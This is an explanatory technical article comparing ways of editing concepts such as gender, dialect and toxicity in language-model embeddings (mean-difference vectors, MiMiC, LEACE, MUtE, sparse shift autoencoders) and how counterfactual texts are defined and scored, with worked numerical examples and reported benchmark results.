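| Next value in a cycle | any month to the following month | A rotation in a plane |
| Further along an open curve | any year to the following year | A path along the curve; one vector is adequate only over short stretches |
| From many subjects to a shared object | country to continent | An affine map whose matrix merges the subjects |
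| Up one level in a hierarchy | city to country, country to region | A separate affine map for each level and domain |
| From a subject to one of hundreds of names | company to chief executive | No affine map found so far |

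## When is adding one vector the best way to change a concept?

One vector may be enough to change a text from one known concept value to another, but someone still has to find it. Counterfactual pairs are scarce, so researchers usually start from two separate collections, such as biographies of men and biographies of women, and fit an edit to the statistics of each. Call the original class i and the target class j, with average vectors μᵢ and μⱼ, and write δ = μⱼ − μᵢ for the mean-difference vector. Four common edits are:

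| Edit | New vector for x | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | x + δ | Give class i the average of class j |
| MiMiC | μⱼ + A(x − μᵢ) | Match the covariance as well |
| MiMiC+ | μⱼ + A(x − μᵢ) + αδ | Push further towards the target value |
| LEACE | x − t(x)δ | Stop linear classifiers from predicting the concept |

Here A is a matrix that adjusts the spread of the class, α is a number the editor chooses, and t(x) is a number that depends on x. The first three edits apply only to texts in class i, so the editor has to know or predict each text's class. LEACE applies to every text and has no target value.

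### The smallest change that moves the average

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all the affine maps that give class i the same average as class j, the translation x + δ changes class i's vectors the least. Here δ is class j's average minus class i's, and the change is measured by the mean squared distance between each vector and its edited version.

We can see why by looking at how far each vector moves. The averages match only if the average displacement is δ, and the mean squared displacement is then

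|δ|² + the variance of the displacements

The first term is the same for every map that meets the constraint. The second is zero only if every vector moves by the same amount. This argument holds for classes of any shape and rules out non-linear maps as well as affine ones.

However, the smallest edit isn't always the correct one, as the nurse and pilot examples showed. The proof doesn't use the true offsets, so a translation is the smallest edit even for a concept whose offsets vary widely.

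A second argument for δ concerns its direction. A model's own concept of truth, for example, may differ from the labels people assign, so we may not know the weights w the model uses to read it. In a blog post, EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, proves that w·δ is positive for every linear classifier that predicts our labels better than a constant guess, so adding δ raises the score of every such classifier.

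No other direction has this guarantee. For example, if δ is (1, 0), the direction (1, 0.2) is close to it, but adding (1, 0.2) lowers the score of a classifier with weights (0.1, −1) by 0.1, while adding δ raises it by 0.1. The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, so the increase may be tiny, and the edit may still alter the rest of the meaning.

### Matching the spread

A translation doesn't change how spread out a class is. If the target class is more spread out than the source class, a non-linear classifier can still use the difference to tell edited vectors from real ones. Singh and colleagues therefore also required the covariances to match, and called the resulting edit MiMiC, for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals".

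In one dimension, let the classes have standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ. The map ax + b multiplies the standard deviation by the size of a, so a must be σⱼ/σᵢ or −σⱼ/σᵢ. The positive value is cheaper, because the displacements then have variance (σⱼ − σᵢ)² instead of (σⱼ + σᵢ)². Choosing b to match the averages gives

x → μⱼ + (σⱼ/σᵢ)(x − μᵢ)

If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the average and standard deviation determine the whole distribution, so this map takes the distribution of class i exactly to that of class j. It is also the optimal transport map between them, so researchers sometimes call MiMiC "linear optimal transport".

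Suppose μᵢ = 0, σᵢ = 1, μⱼ = 4 and σⱼ = 2. The translation moves x = 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, while MiMiC moves it to 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Since x = 1 is one standard deviation above the old mean, MiMiC places it one standard deviation above the new mean. The translation moves x = −1, which is below the old mean, to 3, while MiMiC moves it to 2. The mean squared displacement is 16 for the translation and 17 for MiMiC. The two edits agree for every x exactly when σᵢ = σⱼ.

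Either edit may be wrong for a particular text. If the concept added exactly 4 to every text and the two collections otherwise matched, their standard deviations would be equal. Since they are 1 and 2, the offsets vary, the collections contain different kinds of text, or both. The offsets could vary even if both standard deviations were 1. For example, the maps 4 − x and x + 4 would then produce the same Gaussian target class, but the first would send 1 to 3 and the second would send it to 5.

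With D dimensions, covariance matrices Σᵢ and Σⱼ replace the squared standard deviations. Let R be the square root of Σᵢ, meaning the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues for which R × R = Σᵢ. If both covariance matrices are invertible, MiMiC uses

A = R⁻¹ (R Σⱼ R)^(1/2) R⁻¹

In one dimension, A is σⱼ/σᵢ. If Σᵢ = Σⱼ, the bracket becomes Σᵢ × Σᵢ, its square root is Σᵢ, and A is the identity matrix, so MiMiC is a pure translation. Conversely, if A is the identity, the edit leaves the covariance unchanged, so Σᵢ and Σⱼ must already have been equal.

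Requiring equal covariance matrices is stricter than requiring equal spread in each coordinate. Suppose both classes have variance 1 in each of two coordinates, but the coordinates are uncorrelated in class i and have a correlation of 0.6 in class j. A vector that lies (1, 0) from the average of class i then ends up about (0.95, 0.32) from the average of class j. Matching covariances also requires estimating many more numbers. For 768-dimensional vectors, δ has 768 entries, while each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries.

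Matching covariances also reduces the kind of clustering by gender that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased word vectors. Singh and colleagues prove that, after MiMiC, two random vectors from the same class are on average as far apart (in squared distance) as two from different classes. In the example above, a translation leaves an average squared distance of 2 between two edited points and 5 between an edited point and a real one, while MiMiC makes both 8. The proof covers only the average over all pairs, so small clusters could remain. But among the 128 nearest neighbours of real biographies, the share with the same gender fell to about 52 percent, close to chance.

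### Pushing past the target

MiMiC moves the edited class onto the target class, but some edited vectors may still express the new value only weakly. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a further multiple of the mean difference, with α = 2, in a variant called MiMiC+.

The printed formula for MiMiC+ has the difference the wrong way round, from target to source. In the example, that would send x = 1 to 6 − 8 = −2, away from the target. The formula was evidently meant to give 6 + 8 = 14, which is five standard deviations above the target average. The edited class then has an average of 12 instead of 4, so MiMiC+ strengthens the signal of the concept but loses the match that MiMiC achieved.

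### Erasing with the same vector

LEACE also minimises the mean squared change, but it requires the edited vectors to have zero covariance with the concept label, which is equivalent to the classes having equal averages. Unlike the translation, LEACE applies the same affine map to both classes.

Let μ and Σ be the average and covariance matrix of all the vectors together. The method in *LEACE* subtracts μ from x and uses Σ to whiten the result, which means rescaling so that the vectors have equal variance in every direction. It then finds the part that correlates with the concept, reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it from x.

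For a concept with two values, another EleutherAI post shows that the covariance between the vectors and the label is just δ multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts in class j. The whole procedure then simplifies to x − t(x)δ, with

t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE therefore moves every vector along the mean difference, as a translation does, but by an amount that depends on the vector. In the one-dimensional example, if the classes are the same size, it moves every point to the overall average, 2. With more dimensions, it removes variation in only one.

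A common shortcut is to remove the component of x along δ, using the ordinary inner product. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the data have mean zero and are whitened. Otherwise, the shortcut can change x more than necessary. Suppose μ = 0, δ = (1, 0), and the two coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The shortcut sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), while LEACE sends it to (x₂, x₂). Both edits make the class averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for the shortcut and 1 for LEACE, because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

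Doubling t(x) turns the erasure into a reflection that swaps the two classes. Gaintseva and colleagues tried such reflections, with and without the covariance correction, to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At their strongest setting, the uncorrected edit barely changed toxicity (0.371 before, 0.380 after) and reduced the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. With the correction, toxicity fell to 0.346 and the score for unrelated concepts stayed about the same, at 8.47. Their own method, which makes the vectors' covariance with the source concept match their covariance with the target concept, lowered toxicity to 0.281.

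If the class of each text is known, the smallest edit that erases the concept is again a pair of translations. EleutherAI proves that this edit shifts each class so that its average matches the overall average. If the classes are equally large, this means adding δ/2 to one and subtracting it from the other. EleutherAI warns that this can make the concept easier for non-linear models to detect, because the edit depends on the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

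### How much the covariance term adds

Singh and colleagues compared the edits on short web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They moved the vectors of men's biographies towards those of women's and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. They used a small neural network, with an accuracy of 96.8 percent, to select which vectors to edit.

Their measure of bias was the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, combined over all professions as a root mean square:

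| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Mean difference | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

The covariance term accounts for most of MiMiC's improvement in BERT and Llama, but only about a quarter of it in GPT-2. MiMiC lowered the accuracy of predicting professions by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the edited vectors kept most of the information about profession. The experiment never compared them with the vectors of rewritten biographies, so it doesn't show whether they are correct counterfactuals.

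Saillenfest repeated the comparison but added edited vectors to a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on unedited vectors. On biographies, the gap fell from 0.171 to 0.136 with the mean difference and to 0.099 with MiMiC. On tweets in two dialects of American English, it fell from 0.155 to only 0.154 with the mean difference and 0.144 with MiMiC.

For toxicity, Singh and colleagues fitted the edits to human-labeled comments. They applied these edits to the last layer of GPT-2 large at each generation step where the hidden state was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. Adding the mean difference reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25 percent to 16 percent, and MiMiC reduced it to 9 percent. The text also became less predictable to a larger model, a sign of lower fluency. Its perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean difference and to 30.7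 with MiMiC. Adding the mean difference thus achieved a little over half of MiMiC's reduction in toxicity, with about half the increase in perplexity.

These gains imply that the two classes often have different covariances, but they are weak evidence against constant offsets. Men's and women's biographies cover different mixes of occupations, so their covariances could differ even if changing gender always added the same vector.

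### What else the class averages contain

Fitting an edit to unpaired classes can cause a more serious problem, even when the translation hypothesis holds exactly. Suppose that changing a person from male to female always adds (4, 0), and changing a surgeon into a nurse always adds (0, 5). A male surgeon is at (0, 0). If 80 percent of the men are surgeons and 80 percent of the women are nurses, the average man is at (0, 1) and the average woman is at (4, 4). The difference between these averages is (4, 3), although the true gender offset is (4, 0).

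Adding (4, 3) to the male surgeon gives (4, 3), which is closer to the female nurse at (4, 5) than to the female surgeon at (4, 0). More biographies with the same mixture won't reduce this error, because it comes from the mixture. MiMiC produces the same error here because the two classes have equal covariances. Matching the distributions exactly would also fail, because it would change the occupation of at least 60 percent of the men.

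*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) gives a general formula for this confounding, which splits the covariance between a vector and a concept into two parts. The first is the covariance within each group, such as nurses or surgeons, averaged across groups. The second is proportional to the difference between the groups' average vectors times the difference in how common the concept is in each group. If the concept is gender, the second part is zero when women are equally common among nurses and surgeons.

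Singh and colleagues varied such a correlation using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Half the tweets were always in each dialect, and half were always positive. When half the tweets in each dialect were positive, editing the dialect lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.9 to 75.1 percent. When 95 percent of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy after editing was 63.5 percent. The edit probably removed some information about sentiment, although the classifier also lost dialect as a clue to sentiment. Both edits reduced bias by similar amounts, so matching covariances gave no clear advantage.

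Confounding may also explain why some bias remains after the averages match. In the nurse and surgeon example, adding (4, 3) to every man's vector gives men and women the same average, (4, 4). But male surgeons now score 3 on the occupation coordinate and female surgeons score 0, so a linear classifier will mistake more of the men for nurses. As He and colleagues prove, if gender and occupation are associated, vectors that have equal gender averages and keep a linear signal of occupation must also contain some linear signal of gender within at least one occupation.

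Their remedy is to erase the concept within each group instead of across the whole population. They tested it on chest X-rays, where 88 percent of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of images without one. Ordinary LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict and left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost performance in predicting the diagnosis linearly and left a similar amount of detectable information about the tubes.

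The equivalent for a translation is to compute the mean difference separately for nurses and for surgeons, then average the two. In the example, both differences are (4, 0), the true offset. But this requires a label for every trait that correlates with gender. Avitan and colleagues found that gender edits to real biographies also changed words related to professional life. Controlling for job titles alone might not prevent these changes, because men's and women's biographies can describe the same job differently.

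## What does it change to build the translation assumption into a method?

The mean difference, MiMiC and LEACE all use affine maps. Saillenfest's method, MUtE (Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure), uses more flexible maps, which can match whole distributions. Many maps can do this, and MUtE chooses among them by favoring translations. It both erases concepts and produces counterfactual representations.

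### Erasing one value and restoring another

Perfect erasure gives all classes the same distribution, so that even a non-linear classifier can only guess. Saillenfest also requires that the erased vector and the text's original class together determine the original vector exactly. This rules out sending every text to a single point, which would erase the class but also destroy everything else the vectors contain. To meet both requirements, each class needs its own reversible map to one shared distribution.

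Lemberger and Saillenfest had already used erasure as a step towards counterfactual representations. With reversible maps, only one more step is necessary. Let f be the map for texts about men and g the map for texts about women. To change a man's vector x into a woman's, run f forwards and g backwards:

x′ = g⁻¹(f(x))

The original and its counterfactual have the same erased vector, and the counterfactuals as a group have exactly the distribution of the women's vectors.

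Even a reversible erasure doesn't determine which men's vectors are paired with which women's vectors. Suppose the men's vectors form a round Gaussian cloud centred at (0, 0) and the women's form an identical cloud centred at (4, 0). Subtracting each cloud's centre erases gender, and the counterfactual of the man's vector (0, 1) is then (4, 1). Because a round cloud looks the same after any rotation about its centre, the erasure could also rotate the women's centred vectors 90 degrees anticlockwise and be just as complete and reversible. The counterfactual of (0, 1) would then be (5, 0). Measuring how well gender can be predicted after erasure can't distinguish the two versions.

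### Matching percentiles

MUtE builds its maps by repeating two steps, which Saillenfest adapted from an older technique called rotation-based iterative Gaussianization:

- Rotate all the vectors, using the same rotation for every class.
- In each coordinate, and separately for each class, replace every value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1).

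In each coordinate, a man's vector at the men's median is assigned 0, and one above 84 percent of the men is assigned 1. Each coordinate now has a normal distribution, but the coordinates may still depend on one another. The next rotation mixes them, and the next percentile step removes some of the dependence. The rotations follow the principal components of each class in turn. With perfect class labels and enough mixing, every class approaches the same round Gaussian. Saillenfest used 70 passes for biographies and 100 to 150 for the other datasets.

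After a single pass, each coordinate of the counterfactual is the value at the same percentile in the other class, so medians go to medians. If the women's distribution is the men's distribution shifted by v, every percentile of a coordinate moves by the same amount and the counterfactual is x + v. The two classes coincide after the first pass, so later passes treat them identically and cancel out when we run one class's map backwards. MUtE is therefore a pure translation in this case, however many passes it uses.

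When the classes have different shapes, the map stretches or bends. The first pass stretches any coordinate in which one class is more spread out, as MiMiC does in one dimension, and later passes adjust for how the coordinates vary together. MUtE does not penalize departures from a translation, although Saillenfest calls the bias towards translation "rigid". The bias comes only from matching percentiles along shared axes.

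This preference doesn't single out one natural answer either. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, the men's coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, and the women's coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For a man's vector that lies (2, 0) from the men's average, MiMiC places the counterfactual (0.98, 0.42) from the women's average, while MUtE, which needs only two passes here, places it at (0.95, 0.32), even though both methods reproduce the women's distribution exactly. In the nurse and pilot example, matching percentiles would swap the occupations as the translation did, because percentile matching keeps the order of the points in each coordinate.

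### Texts assigned to the wrong class

MUtE learns its percentiles from texts with known classes, but it usually has to predict the class of a new text first. Suppose the men's values on a line have an average of 0, the women's have an average of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally large, the best predictor puts the boundary at 2 and misclassifies 2.3 percent of the texts. For example, it classifies a woman's text at 1.9 as male. Switching that text's gender should move it to −2.1, but MUtE uses the predicted class and moves it to 5.9, four units in the wrong direction.

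Such mistakes also interfere with erasure. With correct labels, each pass brings a class closer to the shared Gaussian, but misclassified texts go through the wrong map, which can undo some of that progress. Saillenfest keeps the penalty from these errors finite by assigning a tiny minimum probability to every value. The bound on the penalty still grows with the error rate and the number of dimensions, so it doesn't guarantee that the classes will ever match.

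In a test with artificial two-dimensional data, they matched closely enough that a probe's accuracy fell to chance after 20 passes. The probe had initially identified the class of 94 percent of the points in one version of the data and 81 percent in a second version with more overlap, and it fell to chance in both. But the points that MUtE's own predictor misclassified moved in roughly the opposite direction from the correct one. If that predictor was about as accurate as the probe, this happened to nearly a fifth of the points in the second version. Good erasure scores are therefore weak evidence that individual counterfactuals are right.

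### Results on real text

Saillenfest tested erasure with MUtE on gender in GloVe word vectors, gender in biographies, dialect in tweets and religion in online comments. After erasure, probes were about as accurate as always guessing the largest class, with 53.2 percent for gender in biographies and 50.2 percent for dialect. In biographies, MUtE reduced the accuracy of predicting professions from 80.0 to 70.2 percent, while two earlier non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced it to 55.4 and 51.2 percent. On tweets, however, FaRM and KRaM kept more accuracy on sentiment than MUtE (73.3 and 73.1 percent against 71.0) and left smaller gaps between the dialects in how often a classifier recognized the true sentiment.

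The profession results are indirect evidence that MUtE pairs the classes sensibly. If the women's map included an arbitrary rotation, male and female nurses would land in different places, and a classifier could easily confuse them with other professions. But any map that kept professions aligned would do as well on this test, even if it didn't resemble a translation.

How complete the erasure appears also depends on the probe. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover gender after FaRM and other non-linear methods. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the concept. Saillenfest didn't include Obliviator in the comparison. Saillenfest also trained the probes for at most 20 passes through the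 data, so a stronger classifier might recover more than these probes did.

For the fairness test, Saillenfest trained classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 counterfactuals, giving each counterfactual the profession or sentiment label of its original. The gaps below for the mean difference and MiMiC are those from the previous section.

| Counterfactuals from | Biographies: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Tweets: accuracy |
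|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals only) | 0.171 | 78.3% | 0.155 | 75.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.136 | 73.9% | 0.154 | 75.5% |
| MiMiC | 0.099 | 73.3% | 0.144 | 75.5% |
| MUtE*, known classes | 0.099 | 75.6% | 0.114 | 75.3% |
| MUtE, predicted classes | 0.105 | 76.1% | 0.109 | 75.6% |

On biographies, the mean difference achieves about half of MUtE*'s reduction. MiMiC achieves all of it, although MUtE* loses less accuracy. On tweets, the mean difference achieves almost none of the reduction, and MiMiC only about a quarter. Most of the benefit for dialect therefore comes from the ways MUtE departs from a translation, even though Saillenfest justifies the method by the translation hypothesis. This may be because dialect affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary to different degrees in different tweets. However, the two collections may also differ in subject matter, and MUtE would match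 those differences too, as in the example of the surgeons and nurses.

### Is there evidence for the assumption itself?

Saillenfest made the two classes in the artificial data from Gaussian mixtures moved apart along a fixed vector. The counterfactuals moved mainly along one direction, which shows that MUtE can recover a shift that someone has put into the data. Saillenfest says this confirms the geometric assumption, but it is not evidence about whether text encoders represent gender or dialect as such a shift.

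Saillenfest reports no version of MUtE without the preference for translations. The comparisons with the mean difference and MiMiC, including one on decoded sentences, change both the flexibility of the map and its geometry. A simple control would be to randomly rotate one class within the shared Gaussian, which would change only the counterfactuals, not the erasure. A different pairing rule, such as optimal transport between the full distributions, would be a more informative control, because almost any sensible pairing should beat a random rotation.

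In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) did run a control for a different geometric assumption. They assume that the vectors of real texts lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that edits should stay on this surface. Their method trains a non-linear probe and finds the direction in which moving each vector most changes the probe's output. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby real vectors vary, takes a short step, and repeats. The control steps along the full direction instead.

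The experiments covered three concepts, including gender in biographies, in each of 13 language models. Edits were allowed to lower accuracy on another trait, such as profession, by at most three percentage points. Within that limit, the constrained method reduced new probes to chance accuracy on average, while the control left them 9.8 points above chance. The constrained method stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 cases, compared with 30 for the control.

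But the control also changes the size of the steps. In the constrained method, a factor λ multiplies the part of the vector that lies along the edit direction, and the method chooses λ separately for each text to limit how far that text moves. The control uses the average value, 29.31, for every text. Suppose the part along the edit direction has length 0.01 in one text and 1 in another, and each text may move by 0.5. Their values of λ are 50 and 0.5, which average about 25. If the control applies that average in the same formula, it moves the first text by 0.25 and the second by 25. Some of the damage may therefore come from oversized steps rather than from leaving the surface.

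### Learning concept vectors from differences

MUtE requires labels for which class each text belongs to. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses linearity to find concept vectors without labels. It assumes that an embedding is z = Ac, where c lists the values of a text's concepts and each column of the matrix A is one concept's vector. If the concept values change by δ, the difference between the two embeddings is Aδ, because the concepts that stay the same cancel out.

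A Sparse Shift Autoencoder therefore takes as input the difference between the embeddings of two texts. Like other sparse autoencoders, it rebuilds each input as a sum of a few learned vectors. The two texts may differ in several unknown concepts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three.

The method separates concepts by limiting how many vectors each sum uses. In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, the gender vector was (4, 0) and the occupation vector was (0, 5). The vectors (4, 0) and (4, 5) could rebuild every difference just as well, since (0, 5) = (4, 5) − (4, 0), but a pair that differed only in occupation would then need two vectors instead of one. Joshi and colleagues prove that the sparsest solution recovers the true vectors, apart from their order and scale, if the embeddings are linear and the pairs vary enough,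 which requires, among other things, that no two concepts always change together. Under these conditions, the method would avoid the confounding that turned the mean difference for gender into (4, 3).

Their proof also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, although they note that a weaker condition is enough. A concept with two values and a constant offset can change only by v or −v, so the theorem as stated fits the same-direction claim better than the same-vector claim.

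In an appendix, they link constant offsets to affine maps. Let q be the map from concept values to embeddings. If q(c + δ) − q(c) doesn't depend on c, then q has the same slope at c and at c + δ. If this holds for changes of every size, the slope is the same everywhere and q must be affine, q(c) = Ac + b. Conversely, if q is affine, then

q(c + δ) − q(c) = Aδ

which is a pure translation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether someone assumes that models encode concepts linearly or that concept changes are constant shifts.

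The argument needs more than the paper states. The proof covers only one change δ, and a map can shift by a constant amount under that change without being affine. For example, the function c + 0.1 sin(2πc) rises by exactly 1 whenever c rises by 1, but its graph is wavy. The paper's definition of linear encoding is also much stronger than the claim that a linear probe can read a concept.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned coordinates match the concept labels perfectly. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, a linear probe that was given the labels scored 0.77, and ordinary sparse autoencoders scored at most 0.58. On real text, the probe did better than the method, scoring 1.00 against 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.90 against 0.62 for refusal.

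They also compared the learned vectors with the true offsets, but only by cosine similarity, which ignores length. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. When they let the model learn more vectors than there were varying concepts, the match with the labels became much worse, but the cosines with the true offsets improved. This weakens their argument that steering is accurate because the concepts are separated correctly.

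### Training an encoder so that arithmetic works

Both methods leave the encoder unchanged. Another option is to train the encoder so that vector arithmetic works better. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, did this with autoencoders, which pair an encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the sentence from its embedding.

They prove that training for reconstruction alone can leave the geometry arbitrary. If the encoder can place sentences anywhere and the decoder is powerful enough, swapping the positions of any two sentences doesn't change the best achievable reconstruction score, because the training objective treats the sentences as unrelated symbols. The offset from "enjoy" to "enjoyed" therefore need not be the same in two different sentences, or even be short.

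To fix this, they deleted random words from each input and trained the model to reconstruct the full sentence. Sentences that share most of their words can become identical after a deletion, so the same input can come from several different sentences. The decoder's output can change only gradually as the embedding moves, so the best arrangement puts such sentences close together and the rest farther apart. This explains why similar sentences end up near each other, but it doesn't prove that the offsets between them are constant.

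Shen and colleagues then tried vector arithmetic on short business reviews. To change tense, they computed a vector, v, as the difference between the mean representations of 100 past-tense sentences and 100 unrelated present-tense sentences, and added it to or subtracted it from the representations of new sentences. They did the same for positive and negative sentiment. Overlap in the table is the BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with the original, from 0 to 100. Higher perplexity indicates less natural text.

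| Edit | Training | Intended change | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, v | Plain | 9.7% | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| Tense, v | Word deletion | 50.3% | 54.3 | 32.0 |
| Sentiment, v | Plain | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Sentiment, v | Word deletion | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Sentiment, 2v | Plain | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| Sentiment, 2v | Word deletion | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

The data and the network design were the same, so the fivefold improvement for tense must come from the training. Whether a concept behaves like a translation therefore depends on how the encoder was trained as well as on the concept. Adding noise to the embeddings instead of deleting words also works. An autoencoder trained this way changed the tense in 49.0 percent of cases, although its sentences overlapped less with the originals and were less fluent. When people compared the two models on 200 sentences, they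 preferred the word-deletion model for 48 and the noise model for 25.

Many later autoencoders also use vector arithmetic, often for sentiment. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, a survey (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), treats reusable difference vectors as a property designers should aim for, along with others such as being able to change one attribute without affecting the rest.

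The sentiment results show how much those two aims can conflict. If the translation hypothesis held, v would already be the right length, but adding it changed the sentiment of only about a third of the sentences. Adding 2v changed the sentiment of nearly all of them but left very little of the original wording. Some of the wording has to change, since a positive review needs different adjectives from a negative one. But when Shen and colleagues edited "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy", adding v gave "the food is tremendous and fresh", and adding 2v gave "the food is gigantic".

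## What is a correct counterfactual text, and how is it scored?

Shen and colleagues' edited review, "the food is gigantic", is no longer a complaint, but few people would call it the same review with the opposite opinion. To score edits like this one, we need to define a correct edit, and researchers use three definitions.

### Three targets

The table shows an invented biography of a woman and what each definition might require when the concept is gender. The WNBA is the top women's basketball league in the United States, and the NBA is the top men's league.

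| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna Reed studied mathematics at a women's college in Ohio. She played two seasons in the WNBA. |
| Smallest edit that changes the concept | Adam Reed studied mathematics at a college in Ohio. He played two seasons in the NBA. |
| Text that would have been written | Adam Reed studied engineering at a university in Ohio. He played for its team. |
| Smallest edit that flips a classifier | Anna Reed studied mathematics at a women's college in Ohio. She played two seasons in the NBA. |

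The first target isn't fully determined, because someone has to decide how coherent the edited text must be. An even smaller edit would change only "She" to "He", but the text would then describe a man named Anna who attended a women's college and played in a women's league.

The second target includes the consequences of the change. If Reed had been a man, he would probably have had another name and gone to another college, and he might never have become a professional player. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define this target with a causal model, a set of equations for how some concepts affect others. They hold the background factors fixed, give one concept a new value and recompute the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes a text from the new values.

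In Toker and colleagues' model of interviews with nurses, changing a nurse from female to male adds 0.5 to a score that they round to choose the nurse's department. A score of 1.1 becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2 instead of 1, so the nurse moves from intensive care to psychiatry. A score of 0.8 becomes 1.3, which still rounds to 1, so the nurse stays in intensive care. The same change of gender therefore has different consequences in different texts, which makes a constant offset less plausible. Toker and colleagues don't intend these equations to match the real world, and other equations would give other counterfactuals.

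Correct counterfactual texts are hard to write without a causal model. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of a news article about Donald Trump. His presence also affects which adjectives the writer chooses and which other politicians appear. They considered it very hard to rewrite the article about someone else while keeping the other concepts unchanged, so they edited the text's representation instead.

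The third target is a tool for explaining classifiers. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the counterfactual of a text x is the text c that solves

minimize dist(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′

where f is the classifier, y′ is the desired label and dist measures the size of the edit. If the classifier relies mostly on the names of leagues, deleting the W from "WNBA" may be enough, although the text still describes a woman. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give a similar example from laptop reviews. Changing "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" adds a negative word about the trackpad but leaves a positive one beside it.

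The translation hypothesis concerns the first target because it is about counterfactual pairs. The choice of target also affects how we judge the edits in earlier sections. When the mean-difference vector turned a male surgeon into a female nurse, the edit failed under the first target. Under the second, the new occupation could be correct if gender had influenced the choice of career, but not if the two were correlated only because of how the biographies were collected.

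### Where reference texts come from

Most scores compare an edited text with a reference, which is an example of a correct answer. The easiest references to produce come from rules, such as swapping masculine and feminine pronouns. This rule turns "She thanked her brother for his help" into "He thanked his brother for her help", which wrongly changes the brother's pronoun. Rules also need a list of every other word that has to change, and a rule that lists only pronouns would leave a mention of a women's college unchanged.

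People can handle such cases. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. For 99 percent of the edits, at least three of five crowdworkers agreed that the chosen aspect now had the intended value.

But the edits were often large. On a scale where 0 means no change, edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so many reviews lost most of their original wording. The crowdworkers' labels covered only the four aspects and the overall rating, so an edit that also changed the dish from lobster to salmon could have passed. Human references are also expensive. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each took four to five minutes to edit and check and cost about 80 cents.

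Language models can write references cheaply, but they have to guess which consequences of changing a concept to include. Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite their texts and measured how much each rewrite changed another model's predictions. They compared this with the change produced by their own counterfactuals. The average error was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method that looked up similar existing texts with the new concept value. On *CEBaB*, where people had written the references, rewriting by a language model had been the best method. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both tend to edit a text as little as possible, so their rewrites resemble each other but not the causal model's counterfactuals.

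A good rewrite for the first target can be a poor one for the second, so these results don't show that the rewrites were bad. The prompts made less difference than we might expect. Toker and colleagues write that their best prompt let the consequences of the change vary, but in their results a prompt that held every other concept fixed did slightly better (an error of 0.54 against 0.57).

Model-written references can also fail to express the concept. Annotators who read the CVs that GPT-4o wrote for *LIBERTy* could find or infer only 84.7 percent of the intended concept values. Toker and colleagues suspect that filters on sensitive topics such as race caused this.

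### What the scores measure

Concept success is the share of edited texts that have the new concept value, usually according to a classifier. It doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so "the food is gigantic" could count as a success. If the same classifier guided the edits, the score may be high only because the edits exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The most common scores for the rest of the text count the words it shares with a reference. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are the shares of the reference's words and word pairs that appear in the output.

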